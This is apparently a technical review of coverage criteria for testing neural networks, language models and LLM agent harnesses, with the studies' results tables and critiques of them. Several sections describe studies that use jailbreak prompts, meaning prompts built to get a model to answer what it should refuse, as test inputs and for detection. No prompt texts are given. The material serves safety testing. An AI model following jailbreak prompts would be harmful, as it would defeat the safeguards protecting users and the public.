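Developers have to measure neuron-based coverage again whenever they retrain or redesign a network. Byun, Rayadurgam and Heimdahl give an extreme example of how a network's design affects coverage in *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks*. A sigmoid neuron always outputs more than 0, so at a threshold of 0, any single input covers every sigmoid neuron. Tanh neurons can output negative numbers, so a tanh network would have lower neuron coverage on the same tests, even if it performed as well as the sigmoid network.

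Their alternative, manifold combination coverage, examines only the inputs:

1. Train a variational autoencoder (VAE), a pair of networks that learn to compress an image into a few numbers and to rebuild it from them.
2. Divide the range of each number into *k* sections that contain equal shares of the training data.
3. Compress each test image and find the combination of sections, or cell, that it falls into.
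4. Divide the number of cells that the suite reaches by *k*^*d*, where *d* is the number of values in the compressed image.

This criterion is monotonic and order-independent, like other criteria that count cells. An uncovered cell can be more informative than an uncovered neuron, because the second half of the VAE can generate an image for it. Byun and colleagues demonstrated this with a suite of 45 handwritten digits from which they deliberately left out 2s and 6s. The suite covered 34 of 100 cells. Images generated from some of the empty cells showed the missing digits, and another showed a 0 in a style that the suite lacked.

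The number of cells grows quickly. The main experiments used seven values with five or six sections each, giving 78,125 or 279,936 cells. Even the 60,000 MNIST training images could cover at most 77% of the smaller number, so full coverage is unrealistic.

The experiments used ordinary and corrupted images instead of adversarial examples. For each criterion, Byun and colleagues went through a large pool of tests in the same random order and kept a test only if it added coverage, up to 10,000 tests. They compared these selections with a random selection and with a method that selects the tests for which the network's predictions are least certain. The table gives the percentage of tests that ResNet-32 failed.

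| Task | Random | Manifold coverage (six sections) | Surprise coverage (DSA) | Least certain first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 11.0% | 7.6% | 26.6% | 40.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | 11.2% | 11.6% | 17.8% | 43.3% |
| Steering (Udacity) | 17.1% | 40.0% | Not applicable | 55.7% |

Manifold coverage helped greatly on the steering task, where the tests came from different driving conditions than the training data. It was no better than random selection on CIFAR-10 and worse on MNIST, probably because it favours inputs from thinly populated cells, which helps when unfamiliar conditions cause the failures. Surprise coverage did better on both image classification tasks, and this evidence in its favour does not depend on attacks.

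Selecting tests by uncertainty found more failures than selecting them by any coverage criterion, and also requiring tests to add coverage always lowered the share of failures. Uncertainty cannot replace coverage for every purpose, because it ranks individual tests and does not measure what a finished suite has missed. A suite selected by uncertainty may also contain many examples of one weakness. In the retraining experiment, the least certain tests were not consistently better than the others, and no criterion was consistently best.

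Manifold coverage did best at producing a balanced suite, meaning one whose mix of right answers resembles that of the training data. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, random suites for the steering task scored 0.64 and suites chosen by manifold coverage scored between 0.76 and 0.81. This balance is useful if the training data represents the conditions of use. If it does not, the VAE and its cells have the same gaps as the data. For example, a VAE trained only on pictures of ships at sea may have no cell for a ship in dry dock.

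Dola, Dwyer and Soffa's input distribution coverage (2023) also compresses inputs with a VAE. According to Kim and colleagues, it then applies combinatorial testing to the compressed features. Counting combinations within small groups of features keeps the number of test goals manageable. For example, seven features with five sections each have 78,125 full combinations but only 525 combinations of two features. Kim and colleagues report that the measure correlates strongly with fault detection and complements neuron criteria. As with code coverage, the strength of such a correlation depends on whether the test suites are the same size.

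Feature maps replace the VAE's learned features with ones that people can name. DeepHyperion, a test generator, places inputs on a grid whose axes are features such as the boldness of a handwritten digit. For each cell, it searches for an input that makes the network fail or come as close to failing as possible, so the map also shows where failures occur. A developer who sees an empty cell for bold, slanted digits knows to look for such inputs, although some combinations of features may be impossible. However, someone has to choose the features and write code to measure them, and the map cannot reveal gaps in a feature that nobody chose.

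## Neuron coverage on language models, 2024 to 2026

Nearly all the experiments on neuron coverage (NC) described above used networks that classify images or steer a car. Three teams have since measured coverage on large language models. *Understanding the Effectiveness of Coverage Criteria for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2024) and *Antidote or Placebo?* (Ren, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested existing criteria. *RACC* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposed new criteria that count only activity related to safety. Ren and colleagues call their study the first of its kind, although Zhou and colleagues' study appeared two years earlier.

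### Pooling activations over tokens

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and learns to predict the next token. Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of blocks. Each block has an attention layer, which combines information from different tokens, and a feed-forward layer, which processes each token separately. The model applies the same weights to every token, so a text of 40 tokens gives each neuron 40 activations.

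NC needs a single value for each neuron and input, so the tester has to pool these activations. Suppose a neuron outputs 0.1, 0.9, 0.1 and 0.1 for the four tokens of a short text, and the threshold is 0.5:

| Pooling rule | Pooled value | Does the text activate the neuron? |
|---|---|---|
| Highest value | 0.9 | Yes |
| Average | 0.3 | No |
| Last token only | 0.1 | No |

Ren and colleagues average a neuron's activation over all the input tokens, much as DeepTest averages the grid of numbers from a convolutional neuron. Zhou and colleagues mainly use the last token of the query because, in the models they tested, a token's activations depend only on that token and the ones before it, so only the last token's activations can reflect the whole query. With averaging, a change to the text that affects one token in 40 moves the average by only a fortieth as much as that token's activation. Using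 the last token avoids this dilution but misses a neuron that responded only to an earlier word.

Model size limits which coverage criteria a tester can use. Zhou and colleagues needed 5.2 terabytes to store the activations for 8,000 queries, or about 650 megabytes per query. They left out *k*-multisection coverage (KMNC), neuron boundary coverage (NBC) and strong neuron activation coverage (SNAC) because these require each neuron's range over the training data, and running a language model's entire training set through it would take too long. They left out surprise coverage for the same reason.

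Activations also differ in scale from model to model. Zhou and colleagues set the NC threshold at 0.1 for their smallest model, OPT-125M, and at 50 for their largest, Gemma-2-27B. NC percentages are therefore hard to compare across language models.

Finally, a chat model can answer a question well in countless ways, so a tester can't simply compare its answer with a known one, as they can for a classifier that chooses from a few labels. Ren and colleagues mostly avoid this problem by testing classification. For translation and summarization, they use BLEU, which scores an output by how many short word sequences it shares with a reference text. The other two teams study jailbreak prompts, which are written to make a model give an answer it should refuse, and treat harmful answers as failures.

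### Adversarial texts against harmless noise

Ren and colleagues list six models released between 2018 and 2023: BERT, RoBERTa, ALBERT, GPT-2, T5 and LLaMA. They also list six tasks: sorting news by topic, judging sentiment, matching questions, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, translation and summarization. Their introduction, however, mentions five models and four tasks. The main results tables cover BERT, T5 and a 7-billion-parameter version of Llama-2. The newest of these models was about three years old when the study appeared.

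They tested NC, KMNC, NBC, SNAC, causality-aware coverage (published in 2023), and two versions of the covariance-based measure Neural Coverage, which they call NLC and NLC+. NLC uses every input, while NLC+ ignores inputs that would lower the score. Causality-aware coverage estimates which neurons influence which others, and measures the share of the network's connections that a test suite reveals in this way. Three thresholds for NC and three numbers of sections for KMNC brought the total to 11 settings, or 33 configurations across three models.

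Their main experiment asks whether coverage responds to errors or merely to altered text:

1. They took 5,000 texts that the model classified correctly, with equal numbers from each class.
2. They made 5,000 noisy copies by changing characters or words in ways that left the model's answer the same.
3. They made 5,000 adversarial copies with similar kinds of change, this time altering the answer.
4. They measured how much each set of copies added to the coverage of the original texts.

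The table gives some of the increases in percentage points, first for noise and then for adversarial texts. The columns are the three main types of transformer. Encoder-only models such as BERT process a whole text at once, decoder-only models such as Llama-2 process text from left to right and generate new text, and encoder–decoder models such as T5 combine the two.

| Criterion | Decoder-only | Encoder-only | Encoder–decoder |
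|---|---|---|---|
| NC, threshold 0.25 | 0.2 / 0.2 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0.1 |
| NC, threshold 0.75 | 1.9 / 4.1 | 2.4 / 2.6 | 2.8 / 3.0 |
| KMNC, 100 sections | 3.8 / 4.2 | 2.8 / 2.9 | 4.2 / 4.4 |
| NBC | 21.6 / 22.1 | 19.3 / 19.8 | 20.8 / 19.9 |
| Causality-aware coverage | 0.1 / 0.6 | 0.7 / 1.0 | 0.5 / 0.6 |

The first row is close to zero because the original text already covered almost every neuron. On BERT, NC at a threshold of 0.25 was 1.000 before the team added any altered text.

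Ren and colleagues conclude that errors add very little coverage beyond what noise adds. They report an average difference of 0.32% in the abstract and 0.28% in the results section, where the totals they quote give 0.28. However, averaging the 33 increases in their table gives 4.61 points for noise and 4.84 for adversarial texts, a difference of 0.23. The discrepancy doesn't affect the conclusion, because noise alone accounts for roughly 95% of the increase on any of these figures.

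Some results differed from the average. On the decoder-only models, adversarial texts raised NC at a threshold of 0.75 by more than twice as much as noise did. They raised causality-aware coverage by six times as much, although both increases were below one percentage point. The adversarial increase was significantly larger in 16 of the 33 configurations, including all three for causality-aware coverage. Causality-aware coverage may therefore carry some information about errors that averaging over saturated settings and very different scales would obscure.

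Even these small differences may have another cause. An attack keeps changing a text until the model's answer changes, so adversarial texts may contain more changes than noisy ones. The team matched the number of texts and the kinds of change, but does not report how many words changed in each set.

NBC can depend strongly on the number of test inputs. Suppose 5,000 texts set each neuron's range and the test suite is another 5,000 texts from the same source. A neuron's highest output is then equally likely to fall in either set, so the test suite should reach about half the corners outside the ranges by chance. With 10,000 test texts, it should reach about two thirds. On the classification tasks, NBC was 45% to 50% for the original texts and 62% to 70% with adversarial texts added. These values suggest that the ranges came from roughly 5,000 texts and that most of the increase in NBC came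 from doubling the size of the suite. The experiment did not include a set of 5,000 fresh, unaltered texts, which could have tested this directly.

### Diversity and guided generation

Coverage did better as a measure of variety. To test this, Ren and colleagues made slightly altered copies of a small sample of texts, first in a set the same size as the original and then in a larger one. They expected the original set to score highest and the smaller set of copies to score lowest. They counted 26 of 33 classification configurations in which the criteria gave this order, but the count should be 25 based on the printed values. They included NLC+ on T5, which was 0.479 for the original set and 0.481 for the larger set of copies.

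As expected, the larger set of copies usually scored higher than the smaller one, since coverage tends to rise with size. But the original texts scored higher than the larger set of copies in 30 of 33 configurations, even though there were fewer originals. In a similar comparison on images, Yuan and colleagues had found that most neuron criteria usually scored the largest set highest. The difference may come from the alterations. Noise can change every pixel of an image, whereas a misspelling changes one or two tokens, and averaging over the whole text dilutes its effect.

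The team also compared 2,500 texts from one class, 5,000 from the same class and 5,000 split between two classes. Coverage rose in that order in 30 of 33 configurations, if one misplaced decimal point is corrected. The last step matters most because it adds a class without changing the number of texts. For NC at a threshold of 0.75, adding the class raised coverage from 67.5% to 83.0% on BERT, but only from 34.7% to 37.1% on Llama-2.

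Ren and colleagues suggest using coverage when there are no labels yet, to choose a varied set of texts for people to label. Their results make this plausible, but they did not compare it with simpler methods, such as choosing texts at random or choosing those that differ most in wording.

The last experiment used coverage to guide a fuzzer. The fuzzer started with 1,000 texts and generated 10,000 mutants by replacing words with synonyms, changing tenses and repeating words. The guided versions put a mutant back in the queue if it raised coverage.

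| Feedback | Mutants that changed the classification | Fall in BLEU on generation tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,589 | 7.11% |
| NC | 1,604 | 7.56% |
| NBC | 1,815 | 7.94% |
| SNAC | 1,801 | 7.61% |
| All three | 2,045 | 10.65% |

Using all three criteria raised the success rate from 15.89% to 20.45%, a gain of 4.56 percentage points, or 29% more failing texts. The introduction to *Antidote or Placebo?* gives the gain as 3.35%, but the results support the abstract's figure of 4.56. NC alone produced 15 more failures in 10,000 mutants, which could easily be due to chance.

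The larger gains have the same problem as TensorFuzz's lead over random search. The team describes the unguided run as mutating the initial texts, whereas the guided runs also mutated earlier mutants. A text changed several times is more likely to receive a different label, but it may also have lost its original meaning. With three criteria, a mutant has three ways to return to the queue, which could produce longer chains of mutations.

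The comparison also gave both runs the same number of mutants rather than the same running time. With all three criteria, the guided run took about 265 seconds on classification and more than two hours on generation. The team doesn't report a running time for the unguided run, which could have used any time it saved to try more mutants.

### Coverage and jailbreak prompts

Zhou and colleagues ran four kinds of query through Llama-2: ordinary questions, paraphrases of those questions, harmful requests that the model refuses, and jailbreak prompts. They then grouped the resulting activations with a standard clustering algorithm. In an early block, harmful requests and jailbreak prompts fell into the same cluster. By the last block they had separated, while the ordinary questions and their paraphrases stayed together throughout. The activations therefore contain information that distinguishes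 these kinds of query, though a coverage criterion may not use it well.

They next measured coverage on four open models, OPT-125M, Llama-2-7B, Pythia-12B and Gemma-2-27B. The base suite had 1,500 ordinary questions. The criteria were NC, top-*k* neuron coverage, top-*k* neuron patterns, Neural Coverage, and a version of TensorFuzz's measure that counts clusters of activations. They thought coverage under a good criterion should rise little when paraphrases are added to the suite and more when jailbreak prompts are added. The table gives the average change in coverage across the four models' attention layers.

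| Criterion | 500 paraphrases added | 500 jailbreak prompts added | 500 questions replaced by jailbreak prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| NC | +3.2% | +15.2% | +10.7% |
| Top-*k* neuron coverage | +7.5% | +17.4% | +5.6% |
| Top-*k* neuron patterns | +33.0% | +33.0% | −0.3% |
| TensorFuzz clusters | +24.1% | +45.9% | +15.9% |
| Neural Coverage | +2.8% | +44.0% | +41.0% |

As on ImageNet, the pattern criterion counted almost every input as new. Adding 500 queries to a suite of 1,500 raised the number of patterns by almost exactly a third, in proportion to the suite's growth, whatever the queries were. Zhou and colleagues judged NC and top-*k* neuron coverage the most effective because both distinguished paraphrases from jailbreak prompts and behaved consistently across models. Neural Coverage distinguished them more sharply on average but varied much more.

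The last column of the table is the strongest evidence because the suite size is fixed. But the effect depends on which layers a tester measures. In the feed-forward layers, the same replacement lowered NC by an average of 0.5%.

The experiment also does not establish why jailbreak prompts raised coverage. These prompts tend to have unusual formats, while the base suite consisted of everyday questions. Coverage rose on OPT and Pythia too, although neither model had safety training that a jailbreak could bypass. Zhou and colleagues suggest that unusual templates and more varied outputs may be part of the reason. A useful control would put harmless questions into the same formats. If coverage rose as much for these, the increase would reflect the unfamiliar format rather than a failure of the model.

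They also built a detector that uses activations to classify queries as ordinary or jailbreak, and report an average accuracy of 93.61%. The detector could be useful as a defence, but it is weak evidence for coverage because it classifies single queries, not test suites.

### Coverage along safety-related directions

Wei and colleagues argue that most neurons in a language model are unrelated to safety, so counting all of them picks up irrelevant differences. Their RACC criteria count activity only along certain directions in the model's hidden states, the lists of numbers passed between blocks. A direction is a weighted combination of those numbers.

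To find the directions, they take 100 harmful prompts spread evenly over the categories they want to test, known as the calibration set. They record the hidden states these prompts produce in four middle layers, and apply principal component analysis (PCA) to each layer. PCA finds the direction along which the states vary most, then the direction that explains most of the remaining variation, and so on. RACC keeps 64 directions. The value of a prompt *x* along direction *j* is

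*f*ⱼ(*x*) = *v*ⱼ · (*h*(*x*) − average *h*)

Here *h*(*x*) is the prompt's hidden state, the average is over the calibration set, and *v*ⱼ is the direction. Six criteria then count what a test suite reaches:

| Criterion | Goals | A prompt meets a goal if |
|---|---|---|
| Safety feature coverage | 64 directions | Its value along the direction exceeds 5 |
| Top-*k* feature coverage | 64 directions | The direction is one of its two strongest |
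| Feature intensity coverage | Ten ranges for each direction | Its value falls in the range |
| Semantic cluster coverage | 32 clusters of calibration prompts | Its nearest cluster centre is that one |
| Pairwise concept coverage | 2,016 pairs of directions | Its values along both exceed 2.5 |
| Cluster boundary coverage | The same 32 clusters | Its nearest centre is that one, but more than 8 away |

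The first three adapt NC, top-*k* neuron coverage and KMNC. Once the calibration set and thresholds are fixed, all six criteria count goals from a finite list, so they are monotonic and order-independent, unlike Neural Coverage.

Wei and colleagues tested RACC on Vicuna, Llama-2 and Qwen-2.5, open chat models with 7 billion parameters each. They compared it with the five neuron criteria that Zhou and colleagues had used. Each base suite contained harmful prompts from one of two public benchmarks, SorryBench or ORBench, to which they added equal numbers of four kinds of prompt. The table shows the average change across the three models for the six RACC criteria and for the five neuron criteria.

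| Prompts added | RACC, SorryBench | Neurons, SorryBench | RACC, ORBench | Neurons, ORBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More harmful prompts from the benchmark | +5.8% | +8.8% | +11.0% | +7.9% |
| Paraphrases | +1.7% | +7.8% | +6.7% | +21.7% |
| Harmless instructions | +0.8% | +21.6% | +2.7% | +43.3% |
| Successful jailbreak prompts | +7.7% | +9.6% | +17.9% | +12.9% |

Adding harmless instructions raised RACC coverage only a little, but it raised neuron coverage more than any other addition did. The apparent conflict with Zhou and colleagues' finding that neuron coverage responds to jailbreak prompts may come from the studies' different starting suites. Zhou and colleagues added jailbreak prompts to ordinary questions, while Wei and colleagues added ordinary instructions to harmful requests. In both studies, neuron coverage rose when the added text was unlike the text already in the suite.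 Neuron criteria may therefore respond to novelty in general rather than to safety in particular.

However, NC was a weak baseline because it was already at 99% or 100% on the base suites and could hardly rise. Wei and colleagues used a threshold of 0.25 for all three models. Zhou and colleagues had chosen the same threshold for Llama-2 but measured an NC of only 51% in its attention layers and 77% in its feed-forward layers, so the two teams must have measured activations differently. Other baseline criteria started from very small counts. The number of top-*k* patterns on ORBench averaged between 3.5 and 7.75, depending on the model, so a few new patterns could produce a large percentage increase.

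The evidence that RACC responds especially to successful jailbreaks is less convincing than the evidence that it ignores harmless text. On SorryBench, successful jailbreak prompts raised the RACC average by only 1.9 percentage points more than ordinary harmful prompts did. The team later varied the settings and wrote that jailbreak prompts consistently produced larger gains than ordinary harmful ones on the first three criteria, but their SorryBench table for those criteria does not show this in any of its 12 columns.

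RACC rises with the range of harms in a suite. With the number of prompts fixed at 100, the RACC average rose by 21% when a suite covered five categories of harm instead of two, and by 52% when it covered ten. The average for the neuron criteria fell by 4% with five categories and rose by 1% with ten.

In another experiment, Wei and colleagues calibrated RACC on only two categories, then tested three suites. The first covered those two categories, the second covered one of them and one other, and the third covered two different categories. Compared with the first suite, the average RACC score was 10% lower for the second and 25% lower for the third. They present this as evidence that RACC measures the concepts in its calibration set, but it also means that a suite can score worse because it tests harms the calibration set left out. RACC can help find gaps in how a suite covers an existing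 list of harms, but it is a poor guide to harms missing from that list.

Because the calibration set contains only harmful prompts, PCA finds how these prompts differ from one another, which may be mainly in topic, and not how they differ from harmless prompts. The directions may therefore track subjects such as hacking or weapons, regardless of whether a request is harmful. In one of the team's examples, the prompt that added most to pairwise concept coverage was a harmless question about how the model protects user data from hackers.

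The practical tests were more encouraging. In one, half the candidate prompts were paraphrases or harmless instructions, and the team used coverage to decide which batches to select first. They scored each ordering by the area under a curve of useful prompts found, where a random order would score about 0.5. RACC averaged 0.65 on SorryBench and 0.61 on ORBench, while neuron coverage averaged 0.34 and 0.40. RACC therefore beat a random order by a moderate margin. Its lead over neuron coverage was larger because neuron coverage tended to select the harmless instructions first and so did worse than chance.

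### Models that outsiders cannot inspect

All these criteria require access to the model's activations. A company that sells access to a closed model usually returns only the generated text, and sometimes token probabilities. Its own staff could compute coverage, but outside testers could not measure it or check a figure the company published. Ren and colleagues limited their study to open models for this reason, and Wei and colleagues list closed models as an open problem. The largest model in any of the three studies has 27 billion parameters.

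Existing results give an outside tester little reason to expect that coverage measured on an open model will carry over to a closed one. In the attention layers, the same 500 jailbreak prompts raised Neural Coverage by 109% on OPT and by 5% on Llama-2. The increase in NC varied less, from 8% on OPT to 24% on Pythia. Criteria that use only the inputs avoid this problem because they need no access to the model under test. Manifold combination coverage is one such criterion, but Byun and colleagues developed it for images.

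## Coverage of the tools, code and prompts around a language model, since 2025

The developers of a language-model agent write a prompt, choose the tools the model may call, and build a harness, the program code that assembles prompts, runs tool calls and handles errors. They can list these parts and measure how many of them a test suite exercises without looking inside the model. This kind of coverage therefore works even with closed models, on which outsiders usually cannot measure neuron coverage.

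Developers do not yet agree on how to measure coverage of the tools, code and prompts around a language model. According to *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026), each project decides for itself when it has tested enough. Ordinary statement and branch coverage do not measure much of what an agent does, such as which tools it selects, what it delegates and what it keeps in memory.

### One agent, four kinds of coverage

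Take an agent that answers customers of an online shop. It has three tools, which find an order, refund it and send an email. Its prompt gives three instructions: find the order before refunding it, email the customer the outcome, and never reveal another customer's address. The developers want it to work with two different language models. Part of the harness runs the tool calls that the model asks for:

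```
def run_tool(call):
    if not allowed(call):
        return "Refused"
    result = TOOLS[call.name](call.arguments)
    if result.timed_out:
        result = TOOLS[call.name](call.arguments)
    return result
```

The first condition is a permission check that refuses refunds above £100, and the second is a retry rule. Suppose the developers run two tests with the same model. In one, a customer asks where a parcel is, and the agent finds the order and sends an email. In the other, a customer reports a broken £20 mug, and the agent finds the order, refunds it and sends an email.

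| Kind of coverage | Goals | Covered | Gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | 3 | 3 (100%) | None |
| Harness branches | 4 | 2 (50%) | A refused call and a retry |
| Supported models | 2 | 1 (50%) | The second model |
| Prompt instructions | 3 | 2 (67%) | The rule about addresses |

Each of these gaps, unlike an inactive neuron, suggests a test. A developer can ask for a £150 refund or make the refund service time out, and knows what should happen in each case.

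*Automated structural testing of LLM-based agents* (Kohl, Kruse and colleagues, 2026) replaces the model's replies with scripted ones, records each run and checks it automatically. This avoids waiting for a real model to request the right call, which would be slow and unreliable. A scripted request for £150 reaches the refusal branch every time. This test shows how the harness handles the request, but not whether the real model would make it.

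For systems with several agents, *Testing Agentic Workflows with Structural Coverage Criteria* (2026) counts the agents that tests reach, the tools each agent may call, the tools it may not call, and the routes by which one agent can delegate to another.

### Harness code that depends on the model's output

Line and branch coverage apply to a harness as they do to any program. Xiong, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Complex Agents, Shallow Tests*, measured both for ten open-source agents. They focused mainly on code that depends on the model's output, because it has to handle replies that can't be fully predicted. A statement belongs to this code if it uses a value derived from the model's output or if such a value decides whether it runs. Both conditions in `run_tool` qualify because the model chose the call, but code that reads a password from a settings file does not. To find these statements,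 the team wrote an analysis tool that starts at every call to a model and follows the output through the program.

They took candidates from earlier research on agents and kept projects with at least 10,000 stars on GitHub, a release in the previous 18 months and a test suite they could run. They also looked for variety in purpose and included projects in both Python and TypeScript. The ten include the general-purpose agent OpenClaw, the coding assistant Aider and Browser Use, which operates a web browser. Less popular agents may well have weaker tests.

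| Average over ten agents | Whole project | Code that depends on model output |
|---|---|---|
| Line coverage | 49.5% | 44.3% |
| Branch coverage | 36.8% | 41.2% |
| Mutants killed | Not reported | 33.6% |

Xiong and colleagues conclude that the model-dependent code gets too little attention. Its coverage is low, but not clearly lower than the surrounding code's. Its branch coverage was higher than the whole project's in six of the ten agents and less than two percentage points lower in the other four.

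Line coverage of the model-dependent code ranged from 5% in RD-Agent, a research agent, to 93% in Kimi Code, a coding agent. Ranking the ten agents by this coverage gives the same order as ranking them by mutants killed, except that one neighbouring pair is reversed. Part of this agreement is inevitable, because a test cannot kill a mutant in code that it never runs. The comparison also does not control for the size of the test suites. About 38% of the mutants were in code that no test ran, and another 26% survived in code that the tests did run.

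The team also drew a random sample of 700 branch conditions from the model-dependent code. Two people classified each condition by its role in the agent and, separately, by the type of check it makes. The tests fully covered only 26% of the conditions, meaning they produced all the outcomes of each, and did not reach 50% of the conditions at all. The table includes all four types of check, but only the roles for which the paper reports counts.

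| Classification | Category | Conditions | Fully covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role | Handling tool calls | 165 | 63 (38%) |
| Role | Handling feedback from tools and the environment | 87 | 16 (18%) |
| Role | Recovering from errors | 51 | 9 (18%) |
| Role | Orchestration, which controls the flow of the agent's work | 98 | 14 (14%) |
| Type of check | Policy guard | 30 | 15 (50%) |
| Type of check | Value or pattern | 233 | 71 (30%) |
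| Type of check | Presence or shape of data | 330 | 73 (22%) |
| Type of check | Size or threshold | 107 | 20 (19%) |

The tests never reached 62 of the 98 orchestration conditions. Policy guards had the highest share covered, but only 30 were sampled, so the true share could easily be a third or two thirds. Xiong and colleagues suggest that guards are easy to test because a developer can replace the policy function with a fake one. In the shop agent, a fake `allowed` that always returns "no" is enough. Orchestration conditions often depend on earlier events in the run, so a test must first recreate a plausible history.

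### Generating better harness tests

Kimi Code's developers had written reusable helpers for this purpose, including fake models that replay valid sequences of messages. Xiong and colleagues took the helpers as a sign that good harness tests must respect contracts, meaning the data formats, prior states and order of events that each component expects from the others. They built a test generator, HarnessTester, around this idea:

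1. It finds model-dependent code that the existing tests do not cover.
2. It asks a language model to write a test for that code, with instructions to respect the contracts. A fake tool call, for example, must have every field that a real one has.
3. It lets the model look up the definitions of the classes and functions that the test needs.
4. It repeats the process for code that is still uncovered.

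In two hours per project, HarnessTester raised line coverage of the model-dependent code by 25.8 percentage points on average, and branch coverage by 25.4. These gains were 76% and 85% larger than those of the best general-purpose generator on each project. Without the instructions and look-ups about contracts, the average gain in line coverage was only about 13 points, slightly less than that of the best general-purpose generators, so the tool's lead depended on them. Adding its tests raised the number of fully covered orchestration conditions from 14 to 41, out of 98.

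Xiong and colleagues also checked whether the generated tests find real bugs, using 250 that the existing tests had missed and developers had since fixed. Each tool received the location of the faulty code but no description of the bug. A test counted only if it failed on the faulty version and passed on the fixed one, and the team confirmed by hand that it had exposed the right bug. HarnessTester found 43 of the bugs (17%), compared with 15 for the version without contract support and 2 for the rival tools.

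HarnessTester found 122 bugs in recent versions of the agents. Of these, 88 were new, and developers have confirmed 69 of the new ones. This is strong evidence for using realistic test set-ups, but weaker evidence for using coverage to guide testing, because the team chose the target functions in advance in both bug experiments.

One of the new bugs, in Browser Use, is of a kind that branch coverage can miss. Browser Use removes secrets such as passwords from the history it saves, but its function for cleaning lists handles only text and dictionaries and leaves everything else unchanged. As a result, a secret in a list inside another list stayed in the saved file. A test that used a list of numbers would follow the same path through the function without exposing the leak.

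### AgentAssay's five dimensions

Bhardwaj (2026), in *AgentAssay*, combines several kinds of coverage into one figure. AgentAssay is a tool for regression testing, which checks whether a change has made an agent worse. It calculates five values from recorded runs:

| Dimension | Formula |
|---|---|
| Tool | Tools called / tools available |
| Decision path | Different paths observed / estimated number of possible paths |
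| State | 1 − e^(−*s*/λ), where *s* is the number of different states observed |
| Boundary | Parameter limits tested / all parameter limits |
| Model | Models tested / models the agent should support |

A path is the sequence of actions and tool calls in a run. A state is a simplified description of the agent's position in its workflow, its stored variables and its recent conversation. A parameter limit is an extreme value for a tool's input, such as the smallest or largest refund.

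Overall coverage is the geometric mean:

overall = (*C*₁ · *C*₂ · *C*₃ · *C*₄ · *C*₅)^(1/5)

If four dimensions are at 0.9 and the agent has run on only one of its five supported models, model coverage is 0.2 and the geometric mean is (0.9⁴ × 0.2)^(1/5), or 0.67, while the arithmetic mean is 0.76. A single weak dimension lowers the geometric mean more than the arithmetic mean, and a zero in any dimension makes the geometric mean zero. The score does not show which dimension is weak, since it would be the same if the agent had run on most of its models but called only a fifth of its tools.

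Some of the five denominators depend more on people's choices than others. Tools can be counted from an agent's configuration. Developers decide which models to support, so they can raise model coverage by dropping a model instead of testing it. For text parameters, someone has to choose what counts as an extreme value.

Nobody can list all the paths an open-ended agent might take. AgentAssay estimates their number with a formula that ecologists use to estimate how many species live in an area:

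estimated paths = *d* + *f*₁² / (2*f*₂)

Here *d* is the number of different paths observed, *f*₁ is the number observed exactly once and *f*₂ the number observed exactly twice. Suppose a suite produces 10 paths, with four observed once and two observed twice. The estimate is 10 + 16/4, or 14, and path coverage is 71%. One more test then produces a new path. The estimate rises to 11 + 25/4, or 17.25, and coverage falls to 64%, although the suite has improved. Bhardwaj acknowledges that path coverage can fall in this way. It is therefore not monotonic, as Kim and colleagues require of a coverage criterion, and neither is the overall figure. For the shop agent's two tests, the formula gives no answer at all, because no path occurred twice and *f*₂ is zero. (If an agent has an explicit workflow graph, AgentAssay can instead count the paths up to a chosen length.)

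State coverage depends on λ, the number of states the tester expects. Observing 50 states gives 63% coverage if λ is 50 and 22% if λ is 200. Bhardwaj describes this as a chicken-and-egg problem, because the tester has to run tests to estimate λ, which is then used to judge those tests.

There is no evidence yet that the total predicts failures. Bhardwaj states that suites with higher coverage on every dimension should detect more faults and cites an experiment, but its results concern tokens, cost and response times. In a later experiment, which compared cheaper ways of detecting changes in behaviour, the agents passed every test. Experiments with deliberately damaged agents are in preparation.

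### Coverage of a prompt's requirements

Measuring branch coverage of the harness cannot reveal a rule that the developers forgot to implement. *Prompt Coverage Adequacy* (Tambon, Chenouard and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem for programs that a language model has written from a prompt, and leaves agents to future work. One of its example prompts asks for a function that averages the whole numbers from *n* to *m*, rounds the result and converts it to binary, and returns −1 if *n* is greater than *m*. If the model writes a function that ignores the last requirement, a single ordinary test can still run every line of it. A test with *n* = 7 and *m* = 5 would then expose the mistake but add nothing to statement coverage.

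Prompt coverage is the share of requirements that at least one test covers. To decide whether a test covers a requirement, the tool uses a second language model:

1. It splits the prompt into sentences that state requirements.
2. It asks the model whether the test follows from the whole prompt, and records the model's surprise at the answer "yes", which is −log of the probability the model gives it.
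3. It repeats the question while making the model's attention layers give more weight to one requirement, a technique called spotlighting.
4. It counts the requirement as covered if the surprise falls by more than a set threshold.

Suppose the probability of "yes" is 0.60 at first, which gives a surprise of 0.51. If spotlighting raises the probability to 0.75, the surprise falls by 0.22. If it raises the probability to 0.62, the surprise falls by 0.03. With a threshold of 0.1, the test covers the requirement only in the first case. Tambon and colleagues tuned their threshold on a few examples, because spotlighting can shift the probabilities slightly even when a requirement is unrelated to the test.

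Sentences are coarse coverage goals because one sentence can require several things. The second requirement, for example, asks for both rounding and conversion to binary, so a test whose average is already a whole number could cover the sentence without checking the rounding.

The team first checked whether prompt coverage predicts fault detection, using two public sets of Python problems, HumanEval+ and LiveCodeBench. They controlled for suite size, unlike many early studies of neuron coverage. Higher coverage was linked to better fault detection in all four cases, but the strength of the link depended heavily on the problems and on the model used to measure coverage. For suites of three tests on HumanEval+, a rise in prompt coverage from 0% to 100% was associated with a 39-point rise in the chance of detecting a fault when Qwen2.5-Coder measured coverage, and a 15-point rise when Gemma3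 did. On LiveCodeBench, the rise was 7 points with Qwen2.5-Coder and 9 points with Gemma3.

Their next experiment used coverage to generate tests. They chose programs whose faults a few random tests had missed, and asked a small language model, GPT-4.1-nano, to write more tests. The request contained either the faulty program with its uncovered lines marked or the prompt with its uncovered requirements marked. A generated test triggers a fault if the faulty and correct programs behave differently on it. It detects the fault only if its expected answer is also correct, so that the faulty program fails and the correct one passes.

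| Problems | Guide | Faults triggered | Faults detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval+ (88 faults) | Code coverage | 54 | 16 (18%) |
| HumanEval+ (88 faults) | Prompt coverage | 81 | 43 (49%) |
| LiveCodeBench (68 faults) | Code coverage | 35 | 16 (24%) |
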